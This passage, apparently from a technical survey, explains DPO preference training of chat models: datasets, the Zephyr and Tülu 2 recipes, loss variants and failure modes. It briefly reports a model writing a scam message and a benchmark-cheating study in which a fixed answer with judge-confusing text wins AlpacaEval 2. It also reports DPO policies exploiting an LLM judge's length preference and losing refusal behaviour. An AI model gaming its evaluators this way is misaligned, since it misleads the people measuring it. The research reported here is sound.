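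The team deliberately spoiled a quarter of the labels because human labellers contradict each other and sometimes themselves, whereas GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt is very consistent. With human labels, the team saw over-optimization, where the win rate eventually falls as optimization continues, and the noisy pool reproduced it. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate never fell, so a researcher would have concluded that it is safe to optimize for much longer than it really is.

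Dubois and colleagues then ranked the same methods twice, once with simulated labels and judges and once with human ones. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. Including models such as GPT-4 and the raw LLaMA, which are easy to place at the top and the bottom, slightly inflates that figure. For the six methods that the team trained itself, the correlation was 0.94, equivalent to two adjacent methods swapping places. DPO was not one of the six, and the team tested it only in simulation, where it tied with PPO.

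Labels that are good for comparing methods may not be good for training a model to use. The SFT model's win rate was 44%. PPO raised it to 55% with human labels and to 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, but lowered it to 43% with labels from the noisy pool. A group that wants the best model from AI feedback should therefore keep the labels consistent, and add noise only to learn how a method would perform with human labels.

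### Which datasets work best

Ivison and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, a nonprofit), used DPO to train the SFT version of Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, separately on each of 14 datasets. They counted two versions of UltraFeedback as separate datasets. They tested each trained model on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table shows part of the results, and the average also includes factuality, reasoning and coding.

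| Training data | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 56.6 | 44.2 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 69.3 | 52.8 | 91.9 | 61.0 |
| Nectar | 68.2 | 47.8 | 93.1 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 65.6 | 45.4 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 60.3 | 45.2 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| Stanford Human Preferences 2 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
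| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |

UltraFeedback had the best average, and size doesn't explain its lead. When Ivison and colleagues cut Nectar and HH-RLHF down to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, Nectar scored 58.4 and HH-RLHF 57.8. HelpSteer did about as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth of the data. Both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback have a separate score for each criterion, which Ivison and colleagues think helps. When they built the UltraFeedback pairs from GPT-4's single overall score instead, the average was 60.3.

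Some of UltraFeedback's lead may come from how the datasets were compared. Two of the three instruction-following benchmarks use a GPT-4 judge, which gives an advantage to a model trained on GPT-4's preferences. Ivison and colleagues also chose their training settings in pilot runs on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. But UltraFeedback also raised the reasoning score, from 47.8 to 50.9, on benchmarks with fixed answers. None of the datasets changed the factuality score by more than about a point, so DPO on this kind of data seems to change how a model answers much more than what it knows.

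Human votes are not always a reliable source of preference data. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena improved instruction following but cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. Ivison and colleagues conclude that the site's visitors tend to prefer more toxic answers. The safety score also measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the drop may also be due to visitors voting against refusals.

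Ivison and colleagues also split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that had written the answers. Training on 10,000 pairs from each group gave an average score of 57.3 for the strong models' answers, 58.1 for the middling models' and 57.5 for the weak models'. The quality of the answers hardly mattered, as long as GPT-4 had judged which were better.

### Learning from two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the delta), even if it could already write a better answer than either. Training such a model to prefer the better of the two answers can improve it, although training it to imitate that answer would make it worse.

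Their simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, used 5.9 headings per answer on average. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it used 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it barely changed. DPO had amplified the difference between chosen and rejected answers far beyond anything in the data. That is useful if the chosen answers are more correct, but DPO will also amplify any accidental difference.

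The large experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3, the successor to Tülu 2. The standard preference data for this model comes from a pool of strong models, including some with 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scores their answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced everything else. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote every chosen answer, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote every rejected one. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so they used no judge.

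| Preference data for DPO | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Standard Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |

Training on the cheap pairs worked as well as training on the expensive ones, and writing the cheap pairs' answers took about 6% as much computation. The researchers also had GPT-4o label the Qwen pairs. It agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, no better than using the size rule alone.

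"Weak" needs some qualification, though, because Qwen 3B scores 57.5 on the same benchmarks. On average it is as good as the model it helped to train, and it is much better at mathematics (63.1 against 31.2 on the MATH benchmark), so some of the improvement could be ordinary learning from a better model. The Llama pairs are cleaner evidence. Llama 3B scores slightly lower than the Tülu model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (75.7% against 76.0%), yet DPO on the Llama pairs raised the Tülu model's score to 81.5%. About a third of the total gain from the Qwen pairs comes from AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark with an LLM judge, where the score rose from 12.2 to 36.1.

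A proof for a much simpler case gives some idea of why this works. Geng and colleagues treat each model as a linear classifier, which is just a direction in a space with many dimensions, and call the perfect classifier $\theta^*$. Let $\theta_c$ be the teacher behind the chosen labels and $\theta_r$ the worse teacher behind the rejected ones, all of length 1. The cosine of the angle between a teacher and $\theta^*$, written $\alpha$, measures how good the teacher is. Then

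$$\langle \theta_c - \theta_r,\ \theta^* \rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r > 0$$

Preference training pushes the student roughly along $\theta_c - \theta_r$. If one teacher is better than the other, part of this push points towards the perfect classifier, however bad both teachers are. The rest consists of the teachers' errors. With enough dimensions, these rarely align with the student's errors, so the student improves as long as training stops before they accumulate. Language models are far from linear classifiers, so this is an intuition more than an explanation.

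Geng and colleagues also found limits. They built 21 datasets from all possible pairs of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate samples of the answers on a five-point scale. Results improved as the difference in rating grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets made the Tülu model worse than before. Both treated the 72-billion-parameter model's answers as the preferred ones, paired with answers from the 32-billion model in one and the 14-billion model in the other. In those runs the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. The researchers suspect that when both answers are far better than the student can write, DPO teaches it to avoid good answers.

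### What it costs to depend on company models

Apart from the volunteer and forum data, nearly all of these datasets contain answers or labels from company models, and so carry those models' biases. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. UltraFeedback's pool contains both kinds, so its chosen answers probably lean towards OpenAI's style. If GPT-4 also judges the win rate, the same bias raises the score unnoticed. People and models also share a bias towards longer answers. In AlpacaFarm, both the human and the simulated annotators preferred them, and best-of-16 sampling roughly doubled the average answer length, from 278 to 570 characters.

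Some of the copying is easy to spot. In *Research in the Wild*, a set of slides from July 2026, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe what happened when Ai2 used delta learning in its Olmo 3 models. One problem they list is a model that introduces itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. This probably happens because models often say who made them, and if such an answer is the chosen one, DPO makes that sentence more probable. A group can search its data for company names, but it has to know the problem exists, and standard benchmarks don't test for it.

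A dataset can be subject to restrictions beyond its own licence. UltraFeedback has an MIT licence, but its labels come from GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of such data. To avoid this, NVIDIA used only answers from models with permissive terms, signed a contract with the French company Mistral for two of those models, and rewrote the ChatGPT turns in the conversations it borrowed. Such restrictions matter little for a university paper, but they can stop a company from building on the result.

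It is also hard to say whose preferences a model learns from this data. Kilcher and colleagues surveyed OpenAssistant's contributors and found that 89% were men and the median age was 26. Only 270 people answered, so the figures are rough. A small number of very active users produced much of OpenAssistant's data, and a large share of HH-RLHF comes from a few dozen Americans at most. When GPT-4 is the annotator, the preferences are those OpenAI trained into it, shaped by the instructions of whoever wrote the scoring prompt.

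Quality control can narrow the range further. NVIDIA drops pairs on which its annotators disagree strongly, partly because it considers them too subjective. This makes the training data cleaner but also removes questions on which people really differ. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues sought out those questions by asking participants to bring up controversial subjects. Participants also rated how important various qualities are in a language model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. Even PRISM's sample is mostly White, Western and educated, and all of its participants speak English.

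## Training a chat model with DPO on a small budget

A small group can train a chat model in a few hours using a downloaded set of preference pairs. The standard example is Zephyr-7B, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released in October 2023. Tunstall and colleagues published its weights, data, code and settings, so anyone could repeat the training.

### The Zephyr recipe

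The team started from Mistral 7B, which they considered the strongest base model of its size at the time. They first used supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on all of them produced a model that made capitalization mistakes and opened its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization, which was wrong in about 5% of the data, and filtered out unhelpful replies, leaving about 200,000 dialogues.

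After SFT, the team ran DPO on UltraFeedback, with one pair per prompt. The table gives the settings for both stages.

| Setting | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | about 200,000 dialogues | about 64,000 preference pairs |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | 1 | 3 |
| Peak learning rate (size of each update) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size (examples per update) | 512 | 32 |
| $\beta$ | none | 0.1 |

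In both stages, the learning rate rises to its peak over the first 10% of the updates and then declines. One epoch of DPO takes about 2,000 updates.

Tunstall and colleagues' training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. That would cost about $100 to $200 at $3 per GPU-hour, the price Li (2026) assumes for newer H100 GPUs in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* Four A100s would need 8 to 16 hours for the same work. Groups with less GPU memory can use LoRA, which Tunstall and colleagues did not try but expected to give similar results. Li has since used LoRA to run DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with a single H100.

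### What Zephyr achieved

The team's main test was MT-Bench, which has 160 questions, counting follow-ups, in eight areas such as writing, mathematics and role play. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. Zephyr averaged 7.34, against 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, Zephyr won 90.6% of the time and the Llama model 92.7%.

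These scores mostly measure how well a model converses. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, Zephyr scored 61% and Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 70%. Zephyr was also much weaker than the commercial models at mathematics and coding. GPT-4 both labelled Zephyr's preference data and judged its answers, so GPT-4's biases may have raised the chat scores, as Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge.

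To see which steps mattered, the team trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one epoch per step:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO without SFT failed badly. In one example, the model solved a riddle and then kept printing the markers that separate chat turns. It had not learned the conversation format, which SFT teaches by direct imitation.

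The table is weaker evidence for the value of DPO than Tunstall and colleagues suggest. They describe a large increase on both benchmarks, but the AlpacaEval gain over SFT is 0.4 points with a standard error of about 1.2. The MT-Bench gain is more convincing, and the final model, with three epochs of DPO, did better on both tests. Imitating the best answers in UltraFeedback (third row) lowered both scores, while learning from comparisons between answers to the same prompts did not.

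After one epoch of DPO, the model already ranked nearly all of its training pairs correctly, which is normally a sign of overfitting. Two more epochs still improved the chat scores. But when the team had trained the SFT model for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the result worse. A group that copies the recipe should therefore save the model after each epoch and test every saved version.

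Tunstall and colleagues state that they did not consider safety, including whether the model produces harmful outputs or illegal advice. When asked for a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one requesting bank details and added a disclaimer about educational purposes. Its high chat scores do not measure this kind of behaviour.

### Why working settings took until autumn 2023

The first notable DPO models appeared more than four months after the paper. Lambert, a co-author of the Zephyr paper, recalls that it took people until about autumn to find the right data and settings. In *RLHF progress*, a post from that time in the newsletter Interconnects, he attributes much of the improvement to a lower learning rate. Zephyr's learning rate was 40 times lower for DPO than for SFT, so a group that reused its usual SFT rate would have set it far too high.

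The learning rate was probably not the only reason. Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback also appeared that autumn, so the base model, the data and the settings all improved at about the same time. Lambert's account is a participant's recollection, and it cannot show how much each change contributed.

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026) trained a Mistral model on two A6000 GPUs for 13 hours, using LoRA on a compressed copy of the model and a learning rate at least a hundred times Zephyr's. LoRA usually tolerates higher rates than full training, but this run was unstable. Its loss was 4.95 after 500 steps, far above the usual starting value of 0.693, and jumped to 33.7 at step 4,500. With $\beta = 0.1$, a loss of 33.7 means that the policy had moved about 337 units of log-probability in the wrong direction on a typical pair. The loss later fell almost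 to zero, but when they read the model's answers to 100 knowledge questions, they saw no significant improvement. A loss well above 0.693 early in training is a good reason to stop and lower the learning rate.

### Tülu 2 and the step to 70 billion parameters

Zephyr did not establish whether the recipe would work on much larger models. Ai2 showed that it did in November 2023 with Tülu 2, a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. For the largest, the team started from Llama 2 70B and again used UltraFeedback for DPO. The model card on Hugging Face lists the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as Zephyr's. According to Interconnects, the team took the settings directly from Zephyr, and the first run at this size worked. Lambert had never had a first run work before in his career.

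A hosting company's page for *Tulu 2 DPO 70B* lists a score of 7.89 on MT-Bench and a 95.1% win rate on AlpacaEval. Comparing this model with Llama 2 Chat 70B is fairer than comparing Zephyr with it, because Tulu 2 and Llama 2 Chat started from the same base model. The comparison still does not isolate the effect of the training method, since Meta used different data for both SFT and preference training.

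Google provided the computing for Tülu 2 through its research programme, so it was not a small-budget project. The Tülu 2 paper, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), calls for research on why DPO helps, how it affects a model's refusals, and how it compares with PPO at this scale.

### What KTO, ORPO and SimPO change

Once DPO worked, researchers proposed dozens of changes to its loss. KTO, ORPO and SimPO, all from 2024, are among the best known.

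KTO removes the need for pairs. Each training example is a single answer with the label "desirable" or "undesirable", which is the kind of data that thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons produce. If $\rho$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the answer, the losses are

$$\ell_{\text{desirable}} = \lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho - z))\big], \qquad \ell_{\text{undesirable}} = \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z-\rho))\big]$$

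$z$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and it replaces the missing second answer. A desirable answer therefore has to gain more probability than the policy's own answers have gained on average. The curved loss comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, which gives Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) its name. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer compensate for having many more labels of one kind, but they also add to the tuning. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that KTO has three settings, while DPO has only $\beta$.

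ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one stage and drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\Big), \qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the policy's probability for the answer, averaged per token so that long answers don't have values near zero just because of their length. The first term trains the policy to imitate the chosen answer, and the second raises that answer's odds relative to the rejected one. If $p$ is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25. Their ratio is 4, and the second term is $-\lambda\log 0.8$, or about $0.22\lambda$.

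SimPO also drops the reference model, and it scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. Averaging over tokens can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the policy gives the chosen answer a total log-probability of −47 and the rejected one −51. If the chosen answer has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 60, the averages are −1.18 and −0.85, so the rejected answer has the higher SimPO score and training keeps pushing that score down.

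SimPO saves memory by dropping the reference model, but this also removes the term that keeps the policy near its starting point. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that a developer therefore has to stop training before SimPO converges to avoid overfitting.

### Comparing the variants after equal tuning

A new method often looks better because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the baseline. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by testing eight losses, including DPO, ORPO and SimPO, each with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. ORPO normally has no $\beta$, so they added one.

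The tuned methods performed almost equally well when a 3-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts. DPO won 91.2% of comparisons against the reference summaries, SimPO 91.6% and ORPO 90.2%. No method was clearly better on general chat at that size either.

A difference between two groups of losses appeared at 8 billion parameters. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts with an LLM judge, models trained with the four losses that compare the chosen answer with the rejected one scored 19 to 21.5%. Models trained with the four that score each answer separately reached 13.5 to 17.3%. DPO, ORPO and SimPO are in the higher-scoring group, and the differences among them are about as large as the margins of error. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that scoring answers separately wastes some of the model's capacity, because training continues to adjust the model on pairs it already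 ranks correctly. They did not test KTO, which also scores answers separately.

ORPO's main selling point is that it does not need a separate SFT stage, but it performed better with one. It scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 in its original one-stage form and 24.1% after a separate SFT stage, close to DPO's 23.4%.

Li's study covers more variants but tunes them less. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems in about 240 runs, which cost about $705 altogether. The largest comparison ran DPO and 19 variants five times each on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After a correction for testing so many variants, none was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. But ORPO's score of 53.9%, against DPO's 49.8%, still missed the corrected threshold for significance, so the experiment could easily have overlooked a real improvement of a few points.

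SimPO's poor result may come from Li's settings, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. With these values, the loss sets a target that the chosen answer's tokens be, on average, $e^{5}$ or about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's, which is almost impossible in ordinary text. But SimPO came first with the same settings at 7 billion parameters, scoring 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%, though a gap of two points could be chance on a test of 1,319 problems. Li concludes that rankings from small models do not predict rankings at 7 billion parameters, which is a problem for groups that experiment on small models to save money.

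### Checking a claimed improvement

Because the judges favor longer answers, anyone who reports a higher win rate should also report the average answer length. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects for this bias with a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the models, the prompts and the difference in length. It then estimates the win rate as if the lengths were equal. If a model wins 60% of its comparisons and the regression attributes that whole advantage to longer answers, its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

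The correction can change which method looks better. In one of Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests, DPO won 20.0% of comparisons and ORPO 17.8% before the correction. After it, ORPO led slightly, 24.1% to 23.4%. Neither gap is large compared with the uncertainty, so it is sensible to treat the two methods as tied.

A judge can still be unreliable when its scores are corrected for length. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same fixed answer to every prompt. The answer contained text designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing, and it won most of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 even with the length correction. An ordinary DPO run won't produce such text by accident, but a judge that prefers an irrelevant answer can also reward smaller tricks of style. Reading a sample of the answers is a quick way to guard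 against this.

Tests with fixed answers don't need a judge, but their scores can depend heavily on how the software finds the answer. On Li's mathematics test, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when the software accepted only answers in the exact expected format, and 62.9% when it searched the text for the answer. Training that only teaches the format could therefore look like a large gain in mathematics.

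A suite of tests for different skills makes it harder to mistake a narrow gain for a general one. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of DPO, compared the methods on six tests of instruction following, mathematics, science and reasoning. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | KTO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, after basic SFT | 25.4 | 26.8 | 28.6 | 31.6 | 26.4 |
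| Llama 3 8B, after basic SFT | 31.9 | 33.9 | 34.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 34.9 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 32.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.6 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 37.8 |

All four methods helped the models that had only basic SFT but slightly lowered the average for finished chat models from Mistral and Meta. ORPO's large lead in the first row comes mostly from a single test of instruction following, where it scored 28.4% and DPO scored 11.1%. Groups no longer need to assemble such a test suite themselves, since Ai2 released its evaluation code, OLMES, with *Tulu 3* (2024).

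Repeated runs show how much of a gain is luck, but only if the runs really differ. Li discovered that a default in PyTorch, the standard training library, had fed the data in the same order every time, so supposedly independent runs gave identical results. After Li fixed this, two DPO runs of the 3-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), who built the training toolkit AlignTune, warn of another problem: one popular library for faster training modifies another library immediately when loaded. Two runs with identical settings can therefore train differently if they load the libraries in a different order.

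### Choices that recent small-scale work supports

Plain DPO is still a sensible default. Li generally recommends it over its variants, but lists SimPO as an option for LoRA training at 7 billion parameters or more, an exception based on a lead of only two points. Gorbatovski and colleagues found no method clearly better than a well-tuned DPO. KTO is worth considering when the data consists of ratings of single responses, which DPO cannot use directly.

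Zephyr's settings are still a reasonable starting point for a small search, with learning rates around 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a few values of $\beta$. For preference training after SFT, Gorbatovski and colleagues searched learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, and Li used 10⁻⁶.

The SFT stage can be much smaller than Zephyr's. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained models on 1% to 100% of about 208,000 UltraChat dialogues, then applied each preference method. With 10% of the dialogues, about 21,000, the final models reached at least 95% of their full-set score. For models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, Li recommends SFT in place of preference training because it did better than DPO at that size and cost less. That advice may apply only to tasks like school mathematics, where correct worked solutions are available to imitate.

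In 2026, Lambert considered the base model and the data far more important than the choice of algorithm. For a group that mainly wants a good chat model, this suggests spending time on the preference pairs. A group that wants to show a new loss is better needs a larger budget. Testing every combination of six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates takes 24 runs per method. At Zephyr's size and Li's price per GPU-hour, those runs cost about $2,300 to $4,600 per method, before repeated runs.

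## How DPO training goes wrong

A falling DPO loss is weak evidence that a model is improving. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can keep falling while the model's answers get worse. A group can catch most of these failures early with a few extra measurements.

### Likelihood displacement

Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −50 for the chosen answer and −48 for the rejected one, as in the earlier example. A policy that gives them −52 and −56 has the same margin of 6 as the policy in that example, and so the same loss of about 0.437. But the chosen answer has become about seven times less probable, and the rejected one about 3,000 times less, an effect called likelihood displacement. Probabilities add up to 1, so other answers must have gained what these two lost.

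This problem appears in the training logs as a falling implicit reward for the chosen answers. The reward is easy to misread because it includes the factor $\beta$. In the example it is only −0.2, but dividing by $\beta$ gives the actual change in log-probability, −2. The trend matters as well as whether the reward is positive or negative. In *ACPO* (2026), which trained models on images and text, the chosen reward under DPO rose briefly and then declined, but was still positive at the end. The rejected reward fell much further.

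Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, traced where the lost probability goes. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. When "No" was the chosen answer and "Never" the rejected one, the probability of "No" in the small open model OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also collapsed, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

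This happens because of how a model scores tokens. A token's score is the inner product of its own vector and a hidden vector representing the text so far. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. As a simplified example, suppose these vectors have a single dimension that measures agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +1, so training pushes the hidden vector towards agreement. A push of one unit raises the score of "Yes" by 1, lowers "No" by 1 and lowers "Never" by 2. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

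Similar answers make this worse because what they have in common cancels out of the difference. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity):

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the chosen and the rejected answer. Computing the score takes one pass through the dataset and no training. When the researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

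Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more of the harmful requests in a test set called SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a refusal counted as better than a harmful answer. The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the requests, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

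Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised refusals instead. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but keeping more made the refusal rate drop again. The high-scoring pairs were mostly two refusals or two harmful answers, so a group training for refusals can get much of the benefit by pairing each refusal with an answer that complies. Another remedy adds an SFT term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, which directly rewards making the chosen answer more likely. It prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did.

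Some displacement is normal in ordinary chat training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) points out that SFT has often already trained the reference model on the chosen answers, so these resemble its own samples. Averaged over the reference model's own samples, the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is the negative of a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. Any policy that moves away from such a reference model must therefore make the chosen answers less probable on average. In the paper's experiments, the win rate first improved as this happened and declined only later.

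Displacement is riskier on tasks with few correct answers, since the displaced probability is likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four studies in which DPO tended to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning. Lambert thinks the practical effect of displacement is still poorly understood.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, propose a newer remedy called SquaredPO, which changes the loss by dividing $\beta$ for each answer by the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If an answer falls to half its reference probability, its $\beta$ doubles, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model. In their DPO run, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21%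 with SquaredPO.

It is less clear which remedies improve the answers. In one test from *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), DPO with an added SFT term scored about half as high as plain DPO, and so did Cal-DPO, another loss designed to prevent displacement. A group therefore has good reason to compare any fix with plain DPO on its own task. The paper also argues against discarding difficult pairs and uses them for SFT instead.

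### Answers that grow longer

DPO can turn a small difference in length into a large one, as it did in Park and colleagues' dialogue model. Smaller values of $\beta$ led to longer answers.

Park and colleagues used the implicit reward to look for the cause. The reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variation on the policy's own answers. The bias therefore appears mainly on text outside the training data, and a group that checks only its preference pairs will miss it. To detect the bias, the group has to sample answers from the policy during training and record their average length.

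*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the DPO loss is itself sensitive to length, because a longer answer has more tokens through which training can change the margin. The paper's modified loss shortened answers by 10 to 40% while improving performance.

Park and colleagues' own remedy subtracts $\alpha$ points of reward per token from the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty gives

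$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin and $|y|$ the number of tokens. If the chosen answer is longer, the extra term already accounts for part of the preference, so the pair has less influence on the policy. Take $\alpha = 0.01$ and a length difference of 100 tokens. At the start of training, the gradient weight is 0.27 if the chosen answer is the longer one and 0.73 if it is the shorter one, compared with 0.5 without the penalty.

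On dialogue, standard DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked there. With the length penalty, the win rate kept rising over two epochs and ended higher than standard DPO's, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. The researchers suspect that standard DPO quickly exploits the GPT-4 judge's preference for long answers and then fails to learn subtler qualities. At equal average length, penalized models had win rates up to nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. These results all come from one model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the penalty addresses only length bias.

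### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results still get worse if the policy moves too far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses, including DPO. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

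Win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest from its reference model for a given $\beta$ and started to get worse almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to the problem. Runs with a small $\beta$ mostly peaked after a quarter of the first epoch, so a group that saves only the final model can miss the best one.

Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO, $d\,(a - b\log d)$, also fits these curves if the win rate replaces the true reward. Here $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence, and the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. A simple quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the shared formula is weak evidence that the two methods fail for the same reason. The preference pairs also don't determine the probability of most possible answers, so training can move probability to answers nobody has judged.

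The usual training logs do not show the peak in win rate. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the win rate and either the loss or the share of pairs the policy ranks correctly. A length penalty did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) held up better. As Lambert writes it, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

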